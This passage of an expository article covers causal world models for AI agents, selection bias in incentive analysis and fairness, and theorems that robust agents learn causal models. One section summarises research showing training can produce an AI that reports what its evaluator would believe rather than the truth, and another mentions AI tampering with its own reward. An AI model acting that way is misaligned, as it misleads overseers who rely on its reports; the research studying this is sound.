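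The CausalCompose system records what each component does and what then changes elsewhere, and draws an arrow between two components if repeated runs show a consistent response. Before an agent takes an action, the system checks whether the action's prerequisites are in place and what the action is likely to affect. The table gives the percentage of tasks that agents completed in the household simulation ALFWorld and in two customer-service tests from τ-bench.

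| Agent's world model | Household | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8 | 38.1 | 18.2 |
| Learned from past sequences | 37.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| True causal graph | 42.5 | 52.4 | 23.8 |
| CausalCompose | 49.6 | 54.9 | 39.1 |

These tests were small. The household test had 134 tasks, and many of the retail scores match whole numbers of tasks out of 21 (33.3% is 7/21 and 52.4% is 11/21), so one more completed task would often add almost five percentage points. Song and Cai describe most of the agent results as diagnostic comparisons, not precise rankings.

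It is also unclear whether the improvement came from removing the influence of hidden causes, because checking prerequisites would also help an agent that tends to forget steps. In a separate test, highlighting the current goal raised the success rate of agents that already had the true graph from 45% to 75%. Success evidently depended more on being able to use the graph than on having the right one.

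### When a better graph did not mean better predictions

*Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (Ghosh, Paleja and Campbell, 2026) tested the value of the graph more systematically. When several agents cooperate, their hidden intentions affect their actions, and a model may mistake the effects of those intentions for the physics of the environment. For example, it may learn that a car moves because the car beside it moves, when both are responding to a green light.

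Ghosh and colleagues gave each expert action a probability σ of being replaced by a random one. An algorithm searched the resulting records for a causal graph, and a neural network used the graph to set the weight of each input when predicting the next state. They trained 1,240 models on 295 datasets from three simulated tasks: opening doors in the right order, moving around without collisions, and passing in a narrow corridor. They then tested the models on actions very different from those in the records.

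Randomness in the data was a common cause of accurate graphs and accurate predictions. More randomness generally improved both, with errors falling as much as a hundredfold. Among comparable runs, errors in the graph and errors in prediction had a correlation of 0.59, but this is weak evidence that better graphs led to better predictions, because the correlation was 0.69 for a model that never received the graph. When Ghosh and colleagues held the amount of randomness (σ) fixed, the correlation between the two kinds of error fell to −0.01. The randomness therefore screened off one from the other, consistent with Reichenbach's common cause principle.

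Random actions help, as randomised trials do, because they don't depend on anyone's intentions. However, this method assumes that hidden intentions affect the next state only through the recorded actions. The example of the prize and the frog violates this assumption, because the hidden location affects what is in the box whoever opens it. If the expert opened a random box half the time, 75% of the boxes opened would contain the prize, and a model trained on all the records would predict a prize with probability 0.75. To predict the correct probability of 0.5, it would need to know which choices were random.

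Randomness also has drawbacks. Ghosh and colleagues' theoretical bound implies that the number of demonstrations needed can grow as 1/σⁿ for n agents. For four agents, that is 16 times a baseline amount at σ = 0.5 and 10,000 times at σ = 0.1. In the corridor task, models trained on almost entirely random behaviour predicted skilled behaviour poorly because they had seen so little of it. Outside a simulation, random actions by robots or vehicles could also be dangerous.

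The graph did help in some cases. When the researchers stretched a room to include areas absent from training, and the agents could see only part of it, the model with the graph typically made about half the error of the model without it. When the agents could see everything, the graph made predictions worse by excluding useful information. In another test, the researchers swapped which of two doors was open. Both models predicted the doors badly, but the one with the graph kept that error from spreading to its predictions of where the agents would go. The graph made no difference when the researchers changed the rules of movement so that an agent walking into a wall reappeared on the opposite side. The same variables still influenced where the agent went, but in a way that neither model had learned.

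## Incentives of a grade predictor trained on admitted students

A causal graph can help predict what an agent will do as well as what its actions will cause. We can use it to work out which facts the agent would benefit from using and which parts of the world it would benefit from changing. Researchers do this with causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs with added nodes for an agent's decisions and its utility, the quantity it tries to maximise. According to *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026), models of this family have been used to study AI systems that tamper with their own reward and recommendation systems that polarise their users. The analysis starts from a given causal graph, as *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) notes. If the analyst drew that graph without noticing that the data came from a selected or mixed population, some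 of the analysis's conclusions will be wrong.

### Four kinds of incentive

*Agent Incentives* (2021), by Tom Everitt, Ryan Carey and others, illustrates the method with a university that uses a model to predict students' grades. The model sees each student's gender and high school, and its utility is the accuracy of its prediction:

race → high school → education → grade → accuracy ← predicted grade

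high school → predicted grade ← gender

The predicted grade is the decision, and the arrows into it show what the model observes. In this imaginary group of students, gender has no effect on grades. The table lists four incentive concepts and the test for each in a diagram with a single decision, where X is any variable other than the decision.

| Concept | Meaning | Graphical criterion | Variables that meet it here |
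|---|---|---|---|
| Value of information | The agent could do better by observing X before it decides | X is not an effect of the decision, and d-separation does not make X independent of the utility given the decision and the agent's other observations | High school, education, grade |
| Response incentive | Under every optimal policy, some intervention on X would change the decision | After we delete the arrows into the decision from observations without value of information, a directed path runs from X to the decision | Race, high school |
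| Value of control | The agent could do better if it could also set X | After the same deletion, a directed path runs from X to the utility | Race, high school, education, grade, accuracy |
| Instrumental control incentive | The decision affects the utility by way of X | A directed path runs from the decision to the utility through X, or ends at X if X is the utility | Accuracy |

In the first criterion, "utility" means a utility that the decision can influence. Gender fails this criterion because both of its paths to accuracy are blocked. The first path runs through the predicted grade, and knowing the predicted grade blocks it. The second path runs from gender to the predicted grade, and then through the high school to accuracy. Knowing the predicted grade opens this path, because the predicted grade is a collider on it, but knowing the high school blocks it again. We can therefore delete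 the arrow from gender to the predicted grade, and gender has none of the four incentives.

Race has no value of information either, because it adds nothing once the model knows the high school. But it does have a response incentive, because race influences which high school a student attends, so a different race could have led to a different prediction.

The last two concepts distinguish what an agent would benefit from controlling from what it can control. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) notes that a chess program would always benefit if its opponent resigned immediately, even if it had no way to make that happen. Similarly, the grade predictor would be more accurate if every student got the same grade, but its predictions don't influence grades. If teachers saw the predictions and gave more help to students predicted to do well, there would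 be a directed path from the predicted grade through the grade to accuracy, and the model could become more accurate by making its predictions come true.

Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain in *Incentives from a causal perspective* that information can travel along an arrow in both directions, while influence only travels forwards. For example, wet ground is evidence of rain but doesn't cause it. The criterion for value of information therefore uses d-separation. The criteria for response and value of control also use it to determine which arrows to delete. Only the criterion for instrumental control uses directed paths alone.

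If a variable fails one of the four criteria, no assignment of probabilities to that graph can produce the corresponding incentive. If it passes, some assignment produces the incentive, but the actual one may not.

### An admissions example

A constructed example shows what selection does to these criteria. Let home background H and aptitude A be independent fair coins, with H = 1 for a well-off home and A = 1 for high aptitude. Students get a good grade exactly when A = 1, and the university admits every applicant with H = 1, A = 1 or both. A model sees only H and predicts the probability of a good grade, and its utility is higher the smaller its squared error. The diagram for applicants is

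aptitude → grade → accuracy ← predicted grade ← home background

Home background has no value of information here because its only path to accuracy is through the predicted grade. The best prediction is 50% for everybody.

However, the university only has grades for the students it admitted. Its admission rule excludes one of the four equally likely combinations of H and A, so the other three each have probability 1/3 among admitted students. An admitted student from a poor home must have high aptitude, while one from a well-off home has it with probability 1/2. The resulting correlation between H and A is −0.5, and it arises in the same way as the one between flat batteries and broken starters in the garage. A model trained on these students can therefore predict their grades better by using H.

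| Prediction of a good grade | Squared error, admitted students | Squared error, all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 for everyone | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 2/3 for everyone (best for admitted students without H) | 0.222 | 0.278 |
| 1 if H = 0, 1/2 if H = 1 (best for admitted students with H) | 0.167 | 0.375 |

The model that performs best on admitted students performs worst of the three on applicants. It predicts with certainty that every applicant from a poor home will get a good grade, and it is wrong about half of them. If the university used it to choose its next students, the model would rank every applicant from a poor home above every applicant from a well-off one, although the two groups have the same aptitude.

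The incentive also depends on how the university measures accuracy. Suppose the model must predict a good or bad grade, and the university counts only the number of mistakes. Without H, the model should always predict a good grade, and it will be wrong about a third of the admitted students. Using H doesn't reduce the number of mistakes, because students from well-off homes are equally likely to get either grade. H therefore has no value under this measure, even though the graph and the data are the same as before.

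Training a model to minimise the number of mistakes can also make group differences much larger. *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* (Ashurst, Carey and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a model predicts whether job applicants will pass a test. The model's only input is whether an applicant studied mathematics or statistics. Among the applicants, 80% of the men and 20% of the women studied mathematics, and the rest studied statistics. The pass rates are 51% for mathematicians and 49% for statisticians. A model that minimises squared error predicts these rates, so its average predictions for men and women differ by 1.2 percentage points, the same as the difference in their actual pass rates. A model that minimises the number of mistakes predicts that all mathematicians will pass and all statisticians will fail, so it predicts a pass for 80% of the men and 20% of the women,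 a gap of 60 points.

Ashurst and colleagues conclude that a graph can rule out an incentive but can't confirm that one exists. They generated 1,000 random models whose graphs met their criterion for this kind of amplification. When predictors were scored by the number of mistakes they made, the best predictor increased the gap between groups by more than 0.01 in only 20% of the models. Their criteria also assume an optimal predictor, and a real one may be far from optimal.

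### Which criteria survive

To describe the admitted students, we can add admission to the diagram as an effect of both home background and aptitude, and treat it as known. Admission is a collider, so this opens the path

home background → admission ← aptitude → grade → accuracy

and home background gains value of information. We then no longer delete its arrow to the predicted grade, which gives it a response incentive too. It also gains value of control, because the predictor would do better if the entry for home background tracked aptitude more closely. An analyst who left out admission would wrongly exclude all three.

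Pooling can cause the same mistake. Suppose the records in the original grade example come from two universities. At one, 80% of students are women and 80% of students get good grades, while at the other both figures are 20%. Gender makes no difference to grades at either. A model that doesn't know the university should predict a good grade with probability 68% for women and 32% for men, by the same arithmetic as for the disease and the scanner mark in pooled X-rays. Gender then has value of information, although a diagram of either university alone rules this out. This is easy to fix if the records name the university, because gender has no value of information once the model observes the university.

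The criterion for instrumental control remains valid even when home background and aptitude are correlated, because no such correlation, whatever its source, can make the predicted grade influence a student. Hidden common causes and selection effects among the other variables do not create a directed path from the decision. The model therefore has no incentive to influence grades, whether the data cover applicants, admitted students or both.

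It fails if the diagram lacks an arrow that exists for some of the people it describes. Consider a tutoring app that can praise students, with the number of hours they study as its utility. For some students, confidence leads to more study, so the app has an instrumental control incentive on confidence. For others, study leads to confidence, and praise doesn't affect how long they study. An analyst who draws a single acyclic graph for everyone has to choose one direction, as with the two switches that copy each other. If they draw the arrow from study to confidence, they will miss the incentive. The analyst could draw a graph for each group and exclude an incentive only if every graph excludes it, but this requires knowing what the groups are.

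New arrows can also appear after the causal diagram is drawn. A diagram from a year when nobody saw the predictions will be wrong once the university shows them to teachers. *Agent Incentives* acknowledges that analysts may not know the causal relationships and that these may change.

Selection can add a directed path if it depends on the agent's decision. Suppose the university admits applicants with high predicted grades, measures errors only for those it admits, and counts the error for everyone else as zero. The predicted grade then influences accuracy through admission, which a diagram without admission would not show. The model could get a perfect score by predicting that everyone will fail, because the university would then admit nobody.

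Another exception arises when a second system adapts to the first. In a common form of reinforcement learning, an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" scores them by predicting how much reward they will bring. The actor's utility is this score, which depends on the action and not on its effects on the world, so by the single-agent criterion, the actor has no incentive to control the world. Everitt and colleagues point out that it nevertheless behaves as if it had one. The actor benefits from choosing the actions that the critic has learned lead to reward.

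### Fairness judgements from selected data

Errors in the response criterion matter for fairness. By one definition, a decision is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person's race, gender or other protected attribute been different. A response incentive on such an attribute means optimal policies are unfair in this sense, so analysts can use the graph to look for unfairness before anyone builds the system.

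Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, argue that selection undermines most causal models used to judge fairness. Their main example is a predictor of first-year law school grades that uses applicants' college grades and admission test scores. To judge whether it is fair to women, a researcher models what each applicant's grades and scores would have been had they been born the other sex. Such models usually assume that the error terms are independent and that sex shares no cause with the other variables. Together, these assumptions imply that if the men who applied had been born women, their grades and scores would on average have matched those of the women who did apply.

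A randomised trial justifies this sort of exchange, but a comparison of law school applicants does not. In the 1950s, most men who went to college would probably not have gone if they had been born women, so they would have had no college grades to compare.

In the admissions example, home background has no effect on aptitude, but all admitted students from poor homes have high aptitude. A model that makes the usual assumptions would therefore wrongly imply that the admitted students from well-off homes would all have had high aptitude if they had grown up poor. In fact, half of those students would not have got in.

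Fawkes and colleagues require researchers who use such models to justify one of three claims: that the data cover the whole population, as a census does; that selection is unrelated to the relevant variables, as in a random sample; or that the effects of selection cancel exactly. The third claim would violate faithfulness, and they find it hard to defend in practice.

They also derive a test for whether ignoring selection is harmless. If it is, each woman's chance of being in the data is r times the chance she would have had as a man, where r is the overall rate at which women enter the data divided by the rate for men. No chance can exceed 1, so no woman's chance can exceed r. In the Adult dataset, a standard collection of 1994 US census records for predicting income, r is about 0.475. The dataset includes everyone in the census who met certain conditions, such as working at least some hours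 and earning more than $100 a year. Women who met them therefore had a chance of 1, which is greater than r, so no model with the usual assumptions can give the right counterfactuals.

The admissions example fails the same test. The university admits half of the applicants from poor homes and all applicants from well-off homes, so r is 0.5 for poor homes, yet high-aptitude applicants from poor homes are certain to get in. Passing the test would prove little, because it detects only severe cases. Fawkes and colleagues apply it to sex and not to race, because families of different races differ in wealth and education before a child is born. The comparison with a randomised trial is therefore unconvincing for race, even in the whole population.

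If researchers use such a model anyway, a predictor that is counterfactually fair according to the model guarantees only "demographic parity", meaning that predictions have the same distribution for each group in the selected data. In the admissions example, this would require the predictor to ignore home background. Ignoring it happens to be right for applicants, but the reason for doing so would be wrong.

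Another remedy, giving the predictor each person's group, has a similar limit. Ashurst and colleagues proved that, with this information, an optimal predictor that minimises squared error cannot increase the average gap between groups. This guarantee applies only to the population on which the predictor is optimal. The predictor in the admissions example has home background as an input. Among admitted students, 100% of those from poor homes and 50% of those from well-off homes get good grades, and the average predictions match these proportions. Among applicants, there is no gap in grades, but the predictions still differ by 50 percentage points.

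### The cost of adding selection to the diagram

The criteria are theorems about a diagram, and the analyst applied them to one that lacked the admission node. They give the right answers once that node is added, so the error was in the diagram rather than the criteria. There is no obvious way to do without a diagram. Everitt and colleagues argue that most types of incentive cannot be inferred without a causal model.

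But to add the right arrows, the analyst has to know how selection worked. Suppose that, in the admissions example, only the ablest students from poor homes had applied, so all of them had high aptitude, and the university had admitted half of them by lottery. Suppose it had also admitted every applicant from a well-off home, half of whom had high aptitude. The admitted students would be the same as before, and so would the admission rates of 50% and 100%. But home background would now predict grades among applicants, and the model's certainty about applicants from poor homes would be justified.

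No analysis of the admitted students can distinguish these two stories. The university could distinguish them by admitting a few applicants it would normally reject, who would all get bad grades under the original rule and good grades under the lottery. This experiment would cost a university little, but it would be expensive for, say, a bank, which would have to lend money to people it expects to default.

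The right correction also depends on which variables influence selection. *Towards a holistic understanding of Selection Bias for Causal Effect Identification* (2026) compares several cases of estimating a treatment's effect under selection bias. If only the treatment influences selection, one established method works on selected data alone. If background variables also influence selection, the corresponding method needs data on those variables from an unselected population.

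An analyst who knows nothing about the selection process could follow Judea Pearl's advice to draw two-headed arrows by default, and use them to represent selection, as Chen and colleagues do. But the criteria in *Agent Incentives* assume independent error terms, so the analyst would have to replace each two-headed arrow with a hidden common cause, which may not correspond to anything real.

With this caution, the criteria can exclude fewer incentives. Race, gender, high school, education and grade form ten pairs, and if we link all ten, every one of these variables could have value of information, including gender. Since the criteria can only exclude incentives, a diagram in which they exclude nothing is of no use. Removing links lets them exclude more, but for each link removed, the analyst needs an argument about how people got into the data. The added links don't weaken the criterion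 for instrumental control, provided that the agent's decision doesn't influence selection.

Even a correct repair changes what some of the incentives mean. Chen and colleagues warn against intervening on causes of selection in their simplified models, and home background is such a cause. Changing the home background entered on an admitted student's form would alter only the prediction, whereas a different childhood might have kept the student out of the university, and so out of the data. The response incentive in the repaired diagram concerns the entry on the form, but people who ask whether a predictor is fair are often asking about the childhood.

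### Training on questions that people can check

Selection can mislead even developers who understand it completely. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) use causal influence diagrams to study how to train an AI system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things its developers cannot observe. They call an answer honest if the system considers it the most likely one.

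In one of their examples, a model learns to judge whether computer code is correct, using an engineer's verdicts as feedback. It could learn to report either whether the code is correct or what the engineer would conclude. The training data leave out code whose flaws are too subtle for the engineer to find, so the truth and the verdict agree on every remaining example. Both policies therefore get perfect scores in training and give different answers only on the kind of code that was left out.

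Friedl and colleagues represent each distribution shift as an intervention on the diagram and describe an agent by the policy it adopts under each shift. They prove that if the evaluator is always right in training but would make mistakes elsewhere, training may fail to produce an honest agent and instead produce one that predicts the evaluator's verdict. This holds for any training strategy that does not favor some agents over others when all perform optimally on the training distributions. More careful feedback in training cannot remove the risk, because the theorem already assumes that this feedback is perfect.

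A better diagram would help with the admissions example but not with this one. Even if the diagram is correct and the developers know exactly which questions they left out and why, both policies still earn the same reward on the training data. To favour honesty, the developers need either feedback on some of the harder questions or a training method that selects for honest agents in some other way. For example, Friedl and colleagues suggest basing feedback partly on what researchers can learn from inside the model.

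The theorem shows that dishonesty is possible, but not that it is likely. Real training methods probably find some kinds of policy more easily than others, even when the policies score equally well. This could favour either the honest policy or the dishonest one. Saying whether code is correct may be simpler than modelling a particular engineer's blind spots, but a model trained on a lot of human writing may already be good at predicting what people will believe.

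Friedl and colleagues prove the stronger result that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally under all distribution shifts will predict the evaluator's verdict and be dishonest. Their proof relies on Jon Richens and Tom Everitt's earlier theorem that agents this robust must have learned a causal model of their environment.

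## The theorem that robust agents learn causal world models

Researchers have long asked whether an AI system needs to understand causation to cope with new conditions. Judea Pearl argued that human-level AI is impossible without causal reasoning, but agents without any explicit causal model have since adapted to a wide range of tasks. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, proved that any agent that adapts well to a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned a causal model of its environment, however its developers trained it. They justify one of their assumptions with Reichenbach's principle. Counterexamples to the principle could therefore undermine the proof, limit where the theorem applies, or make such agents harder to train.

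### What the theorem assumes

Richens and Everitt describe the agent's task with a causal influence diagram that has one decision and one utility, like the diagram for the grade predictor. They model distribution shifts as local interventions, which replace a variable's value with a function of that value alone. Fixing a patient's blood pressure at 120, raising it by 10 and flipping a switch to its opposite position are all local interventions. A shift can also be a mixture, in which one of several local interventions occurs, each with a given probability.

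The agent learns which shift has occurred and must choose a good policy without further training. Telling the agent about the shift makes its task easier, so whatever it needs to know in this case, it also needs to know when nobody tells it. The theorem has three main assumptions:

1. The variables that describe the environment are causally sufficient, so they include every common cause. The agent doesn't have to observe them all, but it has to cope with shifts in all of them.
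2. The decision doesn't influence anything in the environment that affects the utility. This is true of classifying X-rays but not of driving a car, where each action changes the traffic.
3. The best policy depends on the environment's probabilities. If one policy were best everywhere, an agent could be robust without learning anything.

Under these assumptions, the optimal policies for all mixtures of local interventions determine the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable that influences the utility. This holds for "almost all" environments, which means that if we drew an environment's probabilities at random from a smooth distribution, we would draw an exception with probability zero. One exception is an environment where X changes only how widely Y varies and the expected utility depends only on the average of Y, so the agent has no reason to react to X.

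"Learned" has a fairly weak meaning here. The agent's policies contain enough information for somebody to reconstruct the causal model, but no part of the agent has to resemble a causal graph.

### How an agent's choices reveal a probability

Suppose an agent decides each morning whether to take an umbrella. It scores 1 if it has the umbrella on a wet day or leaves it at home on a dry one, and 0 otherwise. An investigator knows this scoring rule but nothing about the weather, and can ask the agent what it would do under any shift. In fact, the day stays dry with probability 0.7 when the wind is from the east and 0.1 when it is from the west. (These probabilities come from an example by Ceriscioli and Mohan, in *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*.) The investigator can recover them as follows:

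1. Ask what the agent would do given do(wind = east). It leaves the umbrella at home.
2. Find an intervention that reverses this decision. The scoring rule alone shows that do(rain = yes) will.
3. Mix the two, so that the east wind occurs with probability q and certain rain with probability 1 − q. Ask the agent about many random values of q, and note where its decision switches.

| q | Expected score without umbrella | Expected score with umbrella |
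|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 5/7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The decision switches at q = 5/7. If p is the unknown probability of a dry day in an east wind, the expected score is pq without the umbrella and 1 − pq with it. These are equal at the switch, so p = 1/(2q) = 0.7.

In a west wind, the agent takes the umbrella, so the investigator mixes do(wind = west) with do(rain = no). The agent switches at q = 5/9, which implies that the probability of rain in a west wind is 0.9. That probability is 0.3 in an east wind, so the graph must have an arrow from wind to rain.

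The investigator then works backwards from the utility. To find out how often the wind is from the west, they leave the wind alone and measure the overall probability of rain by the same method. If that probability is 0.5, and w is the probability of a west wind, then 0.9w + 0.3(1 − w) = 0.5, so w = 1/3. The investigator next studies the causes of the wind, and continues until they have covered everything that influences the utility. The agent in this example never observes the wind, and its only output is a decision about an umbrella. Richens and Everitt find it surprising that the responses of a single variable are enough to recover a whole graph.

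### Agents that make small mistakes

No real agent is optimal under every shift, so Richens and Everitt also proved a version of the theorem for agents whose regret is at most δ. Regret is the expected utility an agent loses compared with the best policy. When δ is small, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to δ.

If δ is 0.1 in the umbrella example, the agent may choose either option whenever their expected scores differ by no more than 0.1, which happens for q between about 0.64 and 0.79. The investigator's estimate of p could then be anything from about 0.64 to 0.78. If the wind changed the probability of rain only from 0.30 to 0.33, the investigator might be unable to detect the change. The recovered graph may therefore lack weak arrows, but it will contain no false ones.

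The post *proof explained for robust agents learn causal world model* argues that this version relies on three assumptions that the paper doesn't state. A nearly optimal agent must still choose deterministically, its regret must stay within the bound for every observation and not only on average, and its decisions must switch at nearly the same points as an optimal agent's. The definition of regret doesn't guarantee the last of these, since an agent with a regret bound of 0.1 could switch its decision about the umbrella a dozen times as q rose from 0.64 to 0.79.

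Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 random environments, each with a yes-or-no decision and two hidden yes-or-no variables, one of which influenced the other. When the regret bound was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions, the method still found the right direction of influence in about 90% of environments, compared with 50% for guessing. However, the simulated agents chose at random whenever both decisions were within the bound, and random mistakes tend to cancel out. In the umbrella example, they would move the average switching point back to exactly 5/7. An agent that always erred towards carrying the umbrella would probably give worse estimates. The simulation also tests only how well the method extracts a causal model from an agent built to be robust, not whether training produces such agents.

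The converse, already well known for exact models, is that anyone who has the causal model can work out the best policy for any shift, and for any utility that depends on the same variables. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have all had a certain treatment. To judge their risks without trial and error, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. An AI system would need similar knowledge to do the same.

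### Where Reichenbach's principle comes in

Richens and Everitt assume that the environment consists of variables that influence one another through causal mechanisms, and they note that one can always choose a causally sufficient set of variables. They attribute this assumption to Reichenbach in a footnote, and in an appendix they interpret his principle as the claim that all statistical associations are due to underlying causal structures. They conclude that some causal graph, together with the probability of each variable given its direct causes, describes the process that generates the data.

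This conclusion is stronger than Reichenbach's principle, which implies that each correlation has a causal source but not that all these sources fit into one acyclic graph. Writing a joint distribution as a product, one variable at a time, doesn't show that the corresponding graph is causal, because this can be done for any ordering of the variables. In a causal graph, the same product must also predict the effects of interventions.

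The proof assumes an environment with a causal graph and derives what an agent's policies reveal about that graph. It doesn't use Reichenbach's principle, so a counterexample to the principle can't refute the theorem, but it could show that the theorem doesn't apply to some environment.

Richens and Everitt also note that changing the set of variables in the environment and introducing selection bias are shifts "not naturally represented as interventions". They only require a robust agent to handle shifts that are interventions, and don't claim that agents will never meet the other kinds.

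### What the method returns when a variable is missing

Applying the method to earlier examples shows how much it depends on causal sufficiency. The version in Richens and Everitt's simulation checks whether intervening on either of two variables changes the other. If neither changes, it treats them as independent and multiplies their probabilities. In each row below, suppose that the utility depends on both variables and that the agent chooses optimally under every mixture of local interventions on them.

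| Data | Arrow found | Probability of both, recovered | Probability of both, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| High sea level and expensive bread, in a random year from Sober's table | none | 25% | 50% |
| Disease and scanner mark, in X-rays pooled from two hospitals | none | 25% | 34% |
| Flat battery and broken starter, among cars in the garage | none | 28% | 5% |
| Both switches on, in two groups with opposite causation | X → Y | 21% | 45% |

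In the first three rows, the method misses the correlation completely. In the last row, it stops as soon as it finds that Y responds to X, then estimates how often X is on from cases where Y is held off, and gets 30% instead of 50%. The errors come from the investigator's assumptions that no common cause is missing and that the graph has no cycles. They don't come from the agent, whose choices when nobody intervenes are optimal for the actual probabilities.

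Adding a variable fixes the first two rows. If the graph includes the year as a cause of both sea level and bread price, or the hospital as a cause of both the disease rate and the mark, the variables are causally sufficient. But the theorem then also requires the agent to be robust to interventions on the added variable. Intervening on the hospital makes sense, since somebody could send patients elsewhere, but it is hard to say what setting the year to 1950 would mean. A better fix for trends is to treat each year's sea level and each year's bread price as separate variables, with arrows from one year's value to the next. Such a graph exists for any finite stretch of history and doesn't treat time as a cause.

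Splitting each of the two switches into an earlier and a later reading allows an acyclic graph, which adding the group does not. In group 1 the later reading of Y depends on the earlier reading of X, in group 2 the later reading of X depends on the earlier reading of Y, and no arrow points backwards in time. This supports Richens and Everitt's claim that a suitable set of variables always exists, but the new variables aren't the ones in the dataset. The agent would also have to be robust to interventions that changed only the earlier reading of a switch.

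In the garage, the missing variable is whether the car starts, which is an effect of the faults. The graph for all cars meets the theorem's assumptions, but no graph of only the cars in the garage meets them unless we invent a common cause for their faults. An agent that is robust among all cars should also perform well in the garage. We could recover from its policies how common each fault is among all cars, and then calculate how common it is in the garage.

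The theorem's guarantee can cover such an agent. Richens and Everitt point out that mixtures of interventions can produce any distribution over the environment's variables. Disabling only the battery in 47.4% of cars, only the starter in another 47.4% and both in the remaining 5.3% would reproduce the distribution in the garage. The guarantee therefore applies if someone describes the selected cars to the agent as this mixture, but not if they say only that the cars were selected. Selection is a much more serious problem before training, because an agent trained in the garage may have no way to learn about the other cars.

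### Whether training data can identify the graph

The theorem doesn't show that training produces robust agents. Richens and Everitt write that if the training data can't identify the causal model, an agent can't learn it and so can't generalise. Their result therefore implies that limits on causal inference are also limits on training. When two causal models fit the data equally well but call for different decisions after a shift, no training method can guarantee a robust agent from the data alone.

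For example, suppose an agent has learned from records of the two switches, which agree in 90% of cases. After somebody turns X on, the agent can bet that Y is on, gaining 1 if it is and losing 2 if it isn't. On average, the bet gains 0.7 if X causes Y but loses 0.5 if Y causes X, and the agent can't tell from the records which is true. If the records come from both groups, the bet is worth taking only if group 1 makes up more than about 42% of the cases, and the agent can't tell that from the records either.

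More varied data can help. Richens and Everitt consider a classifier that will be used on a population with different disease rates, where unlabelled images from that population are available. If the disease affects the images, a change in how common it is should change the distribution of images, whereas if the images affected the disease, intervening on the disease would leave that distribution unchanged. Records that name the hospital can help for the same reason, if we know what differs between hospitals.

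Trends are manageable while the process behind them stays the same, because each year gives another observation of how one year's value depends on the previous year's. They become unmanageable when the process changes in a way the records don't cover. Some such changes are still local interventions. For example, if Google's redesign had simply doubled the number of flu searches, a robust agent that knew this could have halved the count before estimating flu levels. Google Flu Trends had no such information and couldn't have obtained it from records made before the redesign.

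Selection can make the problem impossible to solve using the dataset alone, as it did for the grade predictor trained on admitted students and the agent trained only on successful gambles.

A training method might still produce a robust agent if it happened to favour the right causal model. Richens and Everitt stress that deep learning can exploit many kinds of built-in preference, not only explicit causal assumptions, and their theorem allows for all of them. But if two models fit the training data equally well, developers could not tell from performance on those data which one their agent had learned, and would have to test it under the shift itself.

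Most agents also don't need to be robust to every mixture of interventions on every variable. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to fewer shifts requires less causal knowledge. A pneumonia classifier that only has to cope with new scanners and new disease rates could do well without a model of why people catch pneumonia. Robustness to a limited set of shifts seems a more realistic aim for training on imperfect data, though the theorem doesn't establish how much causal knowledge each such set requires.

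### When actions change the environment

The assumption that decisions don't affect the environment excludes most robots and most AI agents. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proved that the result holds without this assumption. In one of the paper's examples, an agent controls a sprinkler and earns a reward when the grass is wet, minus a penalty for using water. The sprinkler affects whether the grass is wet, which affects the reward, so the original theorem doesn't cover this agent.

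An earlier workshop version lists what the investigator must know in advance, including the utility function, the variables the decision directly influences, and the probabilities of those variables given their causes. The variables must still be causally sufficient, so this extension doesn't repair any of the errors in the table. The number of calculations also grows with the number of combinations of values the variables can take, which is just over a million for twenty yes-or-no variables.

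The method also works when a robust agent shares an environment with other agents that follow fixed policies. The investigator can recover the whole graph from the robust agent and then calculate the best policy for each of the others.

For agents that act repeatedly, Ceriscioli and Mohan use partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), a standard model of an agent that sees only part of the state of its environment. They apply the method to two successive time steps and extend the result to all the others if the probabilities linking one step to the next never change. The extension fails in nonstationary environments, where these probabilities do change. Their example is a farm where irrigation makes the soil wetter in the dry season but has almost no effect in the rainy season, when the soil is already saturated. An investigator who applied the method to two rainy days would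 conclude that irrigation doesn't affect soil moisture.

Ceriscioli and Mohan suggest adding time to the state, but then the agent must be able to respond optimally to interventions on time. Alternatively, the investigator could repeat the method for each pair of time steps, but this generally requires a separate set of optimal policies for each pair. This approach may be practical for seasons, because they repeat, but less so for a trend that never returns to its earlier values.

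### Agents that can pursue many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related theorem in which agents face new goals instead of new conditions. Each goal is an instruction such as "reach this state, then that one", or a choice between two such sequences. If an agent can achieve a wide enough range of these goals, its policy reveals the environment's transition probabilities, the probabilities of each next state given the current state and action. The investigator offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals, and its first action shows which it is more likely to achieve. Repeating this with different pairs of goals narrows down the probability.

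Suppose the agent can handle goals of up to n steps, and its chance of achieving each is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. For a transition with true probability P, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, this limit is about 0.11 for goals of 51 steps and 0.03 for goals of 501 steps. Agents that pursue only immediate results are an exception. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent can be optimal even though one can infer nothing about the transition probabilities from its policy.

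They tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about its world model. The average error in the recovered probabilities was still low, and fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to pursue longer goals.

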